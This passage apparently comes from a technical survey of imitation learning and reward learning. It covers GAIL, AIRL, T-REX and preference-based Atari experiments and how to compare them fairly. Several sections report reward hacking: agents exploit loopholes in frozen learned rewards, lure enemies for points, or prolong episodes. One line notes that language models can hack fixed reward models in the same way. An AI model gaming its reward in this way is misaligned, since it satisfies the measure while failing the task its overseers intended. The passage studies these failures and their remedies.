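Here $D(s,a)$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a move came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round, which changes only the notation.) $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their nine tasks. Each round of training has three steps:

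1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains to give the demonstrator's moves a higher $D$ and the learner's moves a lower one.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, with $-\ln(1-D)$ as the reward. The update is kept small because the estimates are noisy.

For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

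If a certain move makes up 30 percent of the demonstrator's behaviour and 10 percent of the learner's, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner's share rises to 60 percent, $D$ falls to 0.33 and the reward to 0.41. Ho and Ermon showed that, against the best discriminator and with $\lambda=0$, the learner minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical.

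The game avoids cloning's main problem because the learner experiences the consequences of its mistakes. When a kart drifts towards the edge of the track, it enters states the demonstrator never visited, where $D$ and the reward are close to zero. Reinforcement learning traces these low rewards back to the steering error that led there. The recordings don't need to show a recovery, but the learner has to find one by trial and error. In DAgger, the expert would supply it.

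In Ho and Ermon's tests, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reported that GAIL needed up to 25 million practice steps to imitate 200 recorded moves, and they cut this about tenfold by reusing old practice data.

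The standard comparison also favours GAIL, because researchers usually keep only every twentieth move of each recording to make the task harder. Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when both get the full recordings.

### Sensitive to settings

Each change to the policy changes the discriminator's training data, and updating the discriminator then changes the policy's reward. If the discriminator becomes too accurate too early, it scores all the policy's attempts as equally bad, so the reward gives the policy little guidance.

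Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks to test which of over 50 design choices matter. One of the most important was whether to rescale each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This choice often mattered more than the reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and rescaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Without regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its data, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

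Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy hardly helped training, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed training up considerably. The cloned policy quickly got worse because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and an untrained value estimate.

One set of choices worked very well across all ten tasks once the researchers adjusted the discriminator's learning rate and the input scaling for each task. But they found these settings by scoring agents with the true reward, which someone who needs imitation usually doesn't have. An adversarial baseline tuned this way can look better than it would in real use.

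Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave several methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots. The table shows mean true returns over five seeds. The first column shows the results of the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 936 | 629 | 421 | 270 |
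| HalfCheetah | 1299 | 509 | −863 | 24 |
| Hopper | 1114 | 1006 | 13 | 445 |
| Walker2D | 536 | 220 | 281 | 322 |

Behavioural cloning beat both adversarial methods on three of the four tasks. The optimiser partly explains their weak results on Walker2D, since it reached only 536 with the true reward while the demonstrations averaged 1107. It doesn't explain the result on Hopper, where it did well with the true reward but GAIL still failed almost completely. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

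### Clues that have nothing to do with the task

The discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour, including differences the learner can't remove. Suppose people filmed the demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. The discriminator can separate the two sets of images by the light alone. If $D$ is 0.01 for every afternoon image, the reward is about 0.01 whatever the robot does, so the robot learns nothing about the task.

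*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) identifies reliance on such irrelevant visual features as a critical weakness of the method. Its remedy is to constrain the discriminator's training so that the reward stays informative. With this constraint, robots learned manipulation tasks from camera images and human demonstrations, and did better than with ordinary GAIL or cloning. The problem resembles causal confusion in cloning, where the clone relies on the wrong cue and takes wrong actions. Here the discriminator relies on the wrong cue, and the reward it produces ignores the actions.

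The discriminator can also pick up irrelevant clues from how people move. Orsini and colleagues compared human and computer-generated demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. With human data, the policies were better when the discriminator saw only states, not actions, the opposite of what they found on most tasks with computer-generated data. They suspect that the learner had to make the same movements at a different speed, which the actions would reveal. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and more regularisation, which suggests that the discriminator easily overfits to a person's habits.

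### Good moves labelled as failures

In training, the discriminator treats everything the learner does as an example of what the demonstrator would not do. This is reasonable at first but becomes less so as the learner improves. Suppose the demonstrator always makes the right move in some situation and the learner makes it with probability $q$. If both are in that situation equally often, the best discriminator gives the right move $D=1/(1+q)$. As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1, GAIL's reward for that move falls from 2.40 to 1.10 to 0.69.

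In theory this does no harm, because a wrong move always earns 0 and the right one always earns more. In practice, the discriminator is a network trained on limited data, and it is still being trained to reject correct moves. Once the policy makes no real mistakes, the discriminator can lower its loss further only by finding accidental differences between the policy's moves and the expert's.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that penalising the learner's behaviour assumes that its current and past versions are worse than the demonstrator. They tested such a penalty in GMMIL, a related method without a discriminator. GMMIL rewards moves that resemble the demonstrator's and can also penalise moves that resemble the learner's. Automatic tuning switched off the penalty in two of the four tasks, so the penalty isn't always useful.

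As a safeguard in AGILE, Bahdanau and colleagues discarded the learner's most successful-looking results before training the discriminator. Another option is a loss function that treats the learner's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad examples. Orsini and colleagues found that this loss worked better than other kinds of regularisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations, though not in general. They also found it best to train the discriminator on as much of the learner's past behaviour as possible. One possible reason is that past behaviour includes mistakes the current policy no longer makes, so the discriminator can still contrast good moves with bad ones.

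### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Researchers convert the discriminator's output into a reward in several ways. All of them give more reward for moves that look more like the demonstrator's, but they differ in sign:

| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$, used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\ln D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

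As with constant rewards, the sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, while $\ln D$ is negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two squares and a goal. The demonstrator goes from square 1 to square 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes to square 2, back to square 1, to square 2 again and only then to the goal. Against this learner, the best discriminator gives $D=0.5$ for moving from square 1 to square 2, $D=2/3$ for entering the goal and $D=0$ for going back. With $\gamma=0.99$, the demonstrator's path earns

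$$0.69+0.99\times1.10=1.78$$

and the learner's detour earns

$$0.69+0+0.98\times0.69+0.97\times1.10=2.44$$

The discriminator correctly marks the backward move as wrong, but the detour still earns more because the agent can collect the reward for the first move twice.

The same bias helps on Hopper. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and more than cloning achieved. As with the constant rewards in offline tests, the agent could learn the task from how episodes ended. The same reward formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

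Their solution is to treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and to have the discriminator score that state too. Being in the end state then earns a reward if the demonstrator finished early, because it resembles the demonstrator's behaviour, but not if the demonstrator never fell. This also restores the assumption in Ho and Ermon's theory that episodes go on forever.

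Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on five tasks where better behaviour makes episodes longer. $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas without the end state, but lost this advantage when the end state was included. They conclude that the bias had caused much of the learning. A good GAIL score on a walking task is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless the experimenters have removed this bias.

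AIRL's formula can give positive or negative rewards, but an untrained learner is easy to recognise, so its rewards are mostly negative at first and it may learn to end episodes early. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank also used this formula for GAIL and left out the end state. That could be why GAIL's return on Hopper was 13, but they didn't test that explanation.

With the end state in place, Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's formula worked best for computer-generated demonstrations and GAIL's, $-\ln(1-D)$, worked best for human ones. In the two tasks with human data, people stopped recording when they considered the job done, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner couldn't match the recordings exactly. If $D$ is 0.001 for a move that no person made, AIRL's formula gives −6.9, and the penalty grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero. GAIL's formula never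 gives less than 0. Orsini and colleagues suspect that avoiding large penalties helps when some mismatch is unavoidable, but they had only two such tasks.

### Why the final discriminator does not describe the goal

GAIL's final reward becomes less informative about the task as the learner imitates the demonstrator more closely. When the two match exactly, $\rho_\pi$ equals $\rho_{\pi_E}$ and the best discriminator outputs one half for every move either makes, so GAIL's reward is 0.69 everywhere. A new policy trained on this reward would learn only to prolong episodes, as the Hopper agent with the constant discriminator did.

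Real training stops before the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, and the reward left in the discriminator can be worse than no reward. Suppose the demonstrator brakes at a certain junction 80 percent of the time, the final learner brakes 90 percent of the time, and both reach the junction equally often. The best discriminator gives braking $D=0.8/1.7=0.47$ and coasting $D=0.2/0.3=0.67$, so GAIL's reward is 0.64 for braking and 1.10 for coasting. These rewards are useful for correcting a learner that brakes slightly too often. But if the experimenters freeze the reward and train a new policy on it, that policy will learn never to brake there, although the demonstrator usually does, because the reward only describes how the original learner should change.

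### How AIRL tries to recover a reward

AIRL, the variant by Fu and colleagues, keeps the game but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The network learns only $f$, and the current policy's probability of the action goes into the formula directly. Since $1-D=\pi(a\mid s)/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$, the policy's reward simplifies to

$$\ln D-\ln(1-D)=f-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

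At a perfect match, $D$ is still one half everywhere because the discriminator can't distinguish the two drivers, but that now requires $e^f=\pi_E(a\mid s)$. At the junction, $f$ would be $\ln0.8=-0.22$ for braking and $\ln0.2=-1.61$ for coasting, so it would still rank braking above coasting.

This $f$ is the demonstrator's optimal advantage, in a version for agents that also get a bonus for varied actions. An advantage is tied to the environment, as the corridor with swapped controls showed, so it may not be useful elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned functions:

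$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping. The hope is that $h$ absorbs everything that depends on the environment and leaves the goal in $g$, which can then be reused on its own. Fu and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The proof needs several assumptions:

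- The demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, so better actions are exponentially more likely.
- The true reward depends only on the state. If the demonstrator also wants to save energy, for example, $g(s)$ cannot represent the cost of an action.
- Each action has a predictable result.
- The environment's states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join all states.

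A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square violates the last condition, because squares are linked only to others of the same colour. Without discounting, we could add 1 to $g$ on every white square and subtract 1 on every black one. The changes cancel over each pair of moves, and a matching change in $h$ leaves $f$ unchanged, so AIRL can't detect them. But in a new environment where the agent can stand still, it can collect the extra 1 at every step by staying on a white square.

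The unknown constant in $g$ doesn't affect the best policy if episodes never end, but if they can end early, it again creates a preference for long or short episodes.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions. It recovered the true reward up to a constant when $g$ depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when $g$ could also depend on the action. However, restricting $g$ to the state can make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained alongside the state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on the action.

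### A good policy with a bad reward

An AIRL generator policy can score well even when the reward learned alongside it trains new policies poorly. In the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, both generator policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, with returns near −5, but new policies trained on the learned rewards in the same maze earned only −27.3 and −30.7.

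Gleave and colleagues gave AIRL generous conditions. They trained it on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations, ran AIRL five times, and kept the run with the highest true return.

Their explanation, that the rewards fail on the moves of an untrained policy, is plausible given how AIRL collects its data. The discriminator compares the demonstrator with the current generator, and late in training both take nearly the same path around the wall. The network may never have learned good values for the rest of the maze, or may have lost them after the generator stopped going there. This didn't harm the generator, which had already learned to stay on the path. But a new policy begins by wandering, so it depends on the reward in the rest of the maze, where the discriminator has had little recent training data.

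The reward learned from preferences, which trained good new policies, was based on broader data. Its clips came from fixed policies (random, expert or a mixture of the two), and a program labelled them using the true reward. Because the two methods differed in the behaviour in their training data as well as in the kind of feedback, the experiment doesn't show that preferences are generally a better source of rewards than demonstrations.

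The optimiser is another possible cause. It could solve the maze with the true reward, but it may have failed to maximise the AIRL rewards. Scoring both the generator and the new policy with the frozen reward would help show which explanation is right. If the new policy earns more learned reward than the generator but does worse at the task, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If it earns less, the optimiser has failed to maximise the reward, because the generator already scores higher. Gleave and colleagues also compared the reward functions directly, without training, and found the AIRL rewards much further from the true reward than the preference-based one was, which suggests that the rewards are the cause.

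Fu and colleagues had more success with their own state-only reward, which trained new policies to reach the goal even after the wall moved. The failure in PointMaze is therefore not inevitable, but the generator's score doesn't show whether it has happened.

### Recovering a reward without a discriminator

Newer methods try to avoid the unstable game. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, extract a reward from a form of behaviour cloning. An ordinary diffusion policy learns to remove noise from recorded actions. Their version, EnergyFlow, learns a single number, called the energy, for each state and action, and the slope of the energy determines how to change a noisy action. Actions the demonstrator is likely to take have low energy.

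The link to rewards comes from the maximum-entropy model. If the demonstrator follows it, then

$$\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\alpha}-\ln Z(s)$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally (including the bonus for varied actions), $\alpha$ sets how random the demonstrator is, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears when we take the slope with respect to the action. Learning to remove noise therefore reveals how $Q^*$ changes from one action to another, and no policy has to practise against a discriminator.

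The method can't recover how good one state is compared with another, which leaves an unknown offset in each state's reward. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this offset can change which policy is best. They subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, so the reward measures how much better an action is than a random one. This puts all states on a common scale, but it still doesn't show which states are better. Any action that is better than average gets a positive reward, whether or not it brings the task closer to completion.

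Ji and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the frozen reward for 200,000 steps, on two simulated manipulation tasks. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the agents staying in familiar states instead of making progress. Agents trained on the centred reward did nearly as well as those trained on a dense reward with access to the true task. Adding a reward for success worked best, which fits the idea that the energy helps guide actions but doesn't fully specify the goal.

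EnergyFlow passed the kind of test that AIRL failed in PointMaze, though on different tasks and in the environment where it had learned the reward. On Square, one of the two tasks, new agents succeeded 95.3 percent of the time, the same rate as the EnergyFlow policy trained by imitation alone.

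## Do learned rewards beat imitation on the task they were learned from?

In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents trained on a learned reward beat an imitation baseline in most of the nine games, though they had more human help and far more practice.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues compared four setups:

- Imitation: the agent learns from an expert game tester's recordings and never practises.
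- Preferences only: the agent practises on a reward learned from comparisons of clips.
- Demonstrations and preferences: the agent first imitates the recordings, then practises on the learned reward.
- Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels: in addition, a program pairs clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and always marks the recording as better.

Most experiments used synthetic labels. The researchers tried 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels per game. Agents with a learned reward were trained for 50 million steps, and the researchers usually ran each experiment three times.

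Training on demonstrations and preferences together beats imitation in every game except Private Eye. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven games. The table gives average scores for the fourth setup with 6,800 labels, alongside scores for the demonstrator and for the same algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
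| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned-reward agent beat the demonstrator's average score only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would have outscored the agent in the other six games, and would have scored eleven times as much in Montezuma's Revenge. The imitation baseline therefore lost most games because it copied the demonstrator badly, an already known weakness of imitation on Atari.

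The optimiser also limited the agents' performance, since the same algorithm fell short of the demonstrator in five games even with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues add that the true-reward column isn't a like-for-like comparison, because their labels covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

### Private Eye and the games that need demonstrations

Private Eye is a detective game in which points are rare. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the program labels them as equal and the reward model learns little from them. Even an agent trained on the true score has trouble beating imitation in this game. Adding preferences to the demonstrations made the agent perform much worse, probably because training on an uninformative reward led it away from the demonstrator's route.

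The automatic labels largely fixed this by training the reward model to rate the demonstrator's behaviour as good even in stretches without points. Ibarz and colleagues note that this approach is closely related to adversarial imitation. In the one game where imitation did better, the learned reward became useful once it rewarded the agent for resembling the demonstrator.

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Private Eye or in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with equally rare rewards. In Hero, extra labels didn't help an agent without demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single game, brought a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

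Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the agent scored about 1,600 without them and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. The demonstrator was a relatively poor player, and the method favours the demonstrator's actions throughout training. Phasing out this preference raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent depends on the demonstrations.

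### Four causes of a bad score

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent with a learned reward might score badly. The reward model may not fit the data, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the annotators may also make mistakes or want something other than a high game score.

Synthetic labels remove both human causes. To check how well the learned reward fit the true one, the researchers let a trained agent play and plotted the two rewards against each other for each stretch of play. The points lie on a straight line if the rewards agree up to a scale and a constant. With synthetic labels, the match was reasonably good in most games, so the agent is the likelier cause of a low score. Scores depended heavily on the algorithm. Learning from preferences alone, this agent scored about 3,000 in Beamrider and 100 in Breakout, while the one used by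 Christiano and colleagues scored 10,000 and 20.

The plots are better evidence than the reward model's training loss. In Enduro, the agent played well even though the loss was more than four times its theoretical minimum. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so the program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model didn't capture these tiny differences, but it still learned that crashes are bad.

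Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the synthetic labels to separate the effect of annotators' mistakes from the effect of their having different goals. The human annotators mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of pairs. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes explain part of the poor result with human labels there, but not the poor results in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

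In Seaquest, the test itself is a further cause. The agent can't see when a game ends, and the synthetic labels penalise the ending only slightly, so it gains more from extra time shooting than it loses by never surfacing for air. The labels also didn't reflect how much more it is worth to bring rescued divers to the surface.

### When people try to guide the agent

Where points were rare, human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trap the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Annotators might have been expected to help most in this setting, because they can reward promising exploration.

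Suppose annotators prefer clips in which the agent walks towards a door. The reward model may then reward each approach without penalizing the agent for walking away, so the agent can keep earning reward by walking back and forth, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. Potential-based shaping would subtract the reward on the way back, but the labels don't force a reward model to do this. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

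Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, possibly because the annotators' guidance worked there. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small performance differences between the two kinds of labels mean little.

### Freezing the reward

All these scores come from agents trained while the reward model was still changing. To test the finished reward functions, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

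In these three games, the learned return kept rising while the game score collapsed. The agents had found loopholes in the learned reward, which is called reward hacking. Language models can do the same when they train against a fixed reward model. Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes to rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward arrives just before the agent picks up a key, the agent can collect it repeatedly by stepping towards the key and back without taking it. In ordinary play the agent picks up the key once, so the learned and true totals still agree over 1,000 steps, and the scatter plot doesn't reveal the loophole.

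When labelling continues, annotators see the exploit as soon as it becomes common and mark those clips as worse. Scores still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially when the labels contained errors, but hacking persisted only when the reward was frozen.

In these three games, the good results depended on continued supervision, so someone who received only the final reward function could not have reproduced them. AIRL's rewards in PointMaze failed in a similar way, though AIRL learned from demonstrations and Ibarz and colleagues relied mainly on preferences.

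### Doing better than a mediocre demonstrator

T-REX learns its reward once, before the agent starts to practise, so its scores come from training on a frozen reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues designed it for demonstrators who play badly but whose attempts someone can rank from worst to best (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019).

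Suppose a robot runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second in three recordings, and a person ranks the faster runs higher. A reward that rises with speed explains the ranking, and an agent trained on it will try to run at 4, while one that copies the best recording would run at 3. But a reward that peaks at 3 would explain the ranking equally well, so success depends on the reward network correctly extending the trend beyond the recorded speeds.

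For each Atari game, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by true score. The reward network learned from these rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. In most games it compared excerpts of 50 to 100 observations, and the excerpt from the better playthrough never started earlier than the one from the worse. This encourages the network to give more reward as the game progresses. A new agent then trained on the frozen reward for 50 million frames with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

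The two baselines were GAIL and BCO, a form of cloning that sees only the screen and has to infer the demonstrator's actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
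| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat both baselines in seven of eight games, but the baselines were weak. BCO never reached the average demonstration's score, and GAIL reached it only in Space Invaders. The best demonstration's score is a harder comparison, because a perfect copy of the best player would score about the same. T-REX also beat that score in seven games, while the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues mostly failed to beat their best demonstrations.

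However, T-REX had a lower score to beat. The best Beam Rider demonstration scored 1,332, while the expert tester in the earlier experiments averaged 16,204. T-REX also learned from rankings, which the imitation methods can't use. The result shows that ranked, mediocre demonstrations contain enough information to train a policy that surpasses the demonstrator, but not that T-REX would beat a policy that imitates a good player well.

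A high score does not always mean that the learned reward was accurate. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly outside the demonstrations. The agent got its 32,346 points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happens in the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

On simulated robots, T-REX beat both baselines, BCO and GAIL, in six of eight comparisons. Its clearest failure was on Ant with the better set of demonstrations, where it travelled 7.3 units, compared with 26.6 for BCO and 54.6 for the best demonstration. On Hopper, GAIL also travelled further than the best demonstration with all three sets, although it is trained only to imitate. A bias towards long episodes may have helped both methods on Hopper, and a control with a constant reward would show how much.

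### Later checks on T-REX

The main results use perfect rankings. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare the Atari recordings, and the majority agreed with the true ranking on 59 to 88 percent of the pairs, depending on the game. With the workers' labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the labels were least accurate. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best player in three of five games and failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman.

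In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used the same 12 demonstrations to look for flaws in such rewards. They drew 200,000 rewards that were plausible given the rankings, rather than fitting just one. They suspected that these rewards gave a little reward for every step, since better players also survive longer. To test this, they used the rewards to evaluate a Beam Rider policy that does nothing, which lets the game run until the emulator stops it after almost 100,000 steps. That policy's true score is 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that really scores 2,587 points.

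An agent trained on the average of these rewards nevertheless scored 5,505 in Beam Rider, so a rollout test alone would not have revealed the flaw. In Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball also had a high predicted return. After the researchers added one game by this policy and one by a trained agent to the ranking, the policy's predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0. This removed the error, much as continued labelling removed the loopholes in the earlier Atari experiments.

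### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison first requires equal human time. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label 750 pairs an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Recording the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game. Even the smallest set, 1,133 labels, takes an hour and a half, longer than the demonstrations for any game. Every learned-reward agent that also used demonstrations therefore had more than twice the human time of the imitation baseline. A fairer baseline would use the extra hours for more demonstrations or for DAgger-style corrections of the cloned policy's mistakes.

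An hour of demonstrating may not take the same effort as an hour of judging, however. The demonstrations came from an expert player, while the annotators only had to judge what they saw. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two groups of 12 people who taught a robot, one by answering preference questions and the other by moving its arm by hand. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. The effort per label can also differ between kinds of labels, so *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures the time per query and plots performance against minutes of feedback. After 20 minutes of feedback, preferences gave considerably better performance than sparse labels, although each preference took longer to give.

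Training a policy on a learned reward also requires practice in the environment, which cloning doesn't need. Fifty million Atari steps amount to about 39 days of continuous play, which is easy in a simulator but hardly feasible on a real robot. Where practice is easy to get, the imitation baseline should be allowed to practise too. Ibarz and colleagues had no such baseline, and the GAIL baseline for T-REX barely worked. The strongest baseline of this kind isn't necessarily adversarial. In the comparison by Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, GMMIL, which has no discriminator, did best overall, though it needed over 10 gigabytes of memory.

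Choosing settings by the true return can also distort the comparison. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to measure the effect. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each of three methods, including cloning and adversarial imitation, then simulated researchers who try 25 combinations and keep the best.

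When Hussenot and colleagues chose each method's settings by true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Some agents beat it by a wide margin, which shouldn't happen in imitation, and they attribute this to selecting by true return. When they chose settings without the true return, all three methods did much worse on tasks with a simulated hand. The best substitute was to compare the states the agent visits with those in the demonstrations. Choosing both the method and its settings this way gave returns close to the demonstrator's. The return under the imitation method's own learned reward was a poor guide. In adversarial imitation this reward keeps changing, so returns from two runs aren't comparable.

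This substitute wouldn't suit T-REX, because an agent that plays better than its demonstrator visits different states and would look like a bad imitator. Held-out rankings or human judgements of the final behaviour would be more appropriate. Brown and colleagues tuned GAIL by its score on two games and report the best of three seeds for each method. Reporting the best seed favours methods whose scores vary more between seeds. If a method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of three seeds averages about 117.

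### Equal amounts of feedback

Two studies from 2025 hold the amount of feedback fixed, though both use simulated feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) learned rewards from six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, with 10,000 examples of each kind, then froze the rewards and trained new agents on them. Rewards learned from demonstrations did best on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. On the other tasks, rewards learned from descriptions, which give an average reward for a group of similar situations, generally did best. On Swimmer and Ant, policies trained on the learned rewards were significantly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

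There were as many demonstrations as comparisons, but the demonstrations took much more work, since each could last 50 steps and a comparison needs one click. The demonstrations were also unusually informative because the expert started from situations that agents at various stages of training had reached, including bad ones. Its recordings therefore show recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack.

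Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward hardly predicted how well the trained policy performed. The correlation was high on Ant, where the policies were mediocre, and lower on Humanoid, where some policies performed nearly as well as the expert, particularly those trained on rewards learned from demonstrations.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, tested different mixtures of feedback with one reward-learning method, LEOPARD. It treats every good demonstration as better than anything the agent does, much like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments. The researchers first found how many preferences alone, or demonstrations alone, LEOPARD needed for moderate performance. A mixture then got half of each amount, so adding preferences meant giving up demonstrations, whereas the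 Atari experiments added preferences without removing any demonstrations. Over 16 runs per condition, demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and a mixture did best on HalfCheetah and a small grid task.

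## Which method holds up when the environment changes?

The main argument for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour is that a description of the goal may still be correct in places where nobody has demonstrated the task, while a memorised way of reaching it may not. For example, if a household robot is given the command "go to the fruit bowl", its reward function only has to recognise a fruit bowl in the camera images, and fruit bowls look much alike from house to house. A policy has to produce the right turns, which differ in every house.

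The drawback of a learned reward is that the robot must be retrained in each new house. The reward doesn't specify how to get to the bowl, so the robot needs a new policy, found by planning on a map or by trial and error. With a cloned policy, the robot can set off at once, which may make cloning the better choice where practice is slow or dangerous.

### Household tasks in unfamiliar houses

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tested this argument on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. About half are navigation tasks such as "go to the cup", and the rest are pick-and-place tasks such as "move the cup to the bed". The agent receives four small images, one for each compass direction, with every pixel labeled by the kind of object it shows. It can step forward, turn left or right, or pick up and put down an object, and it has 30 steps to finish. The researchers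 trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses.

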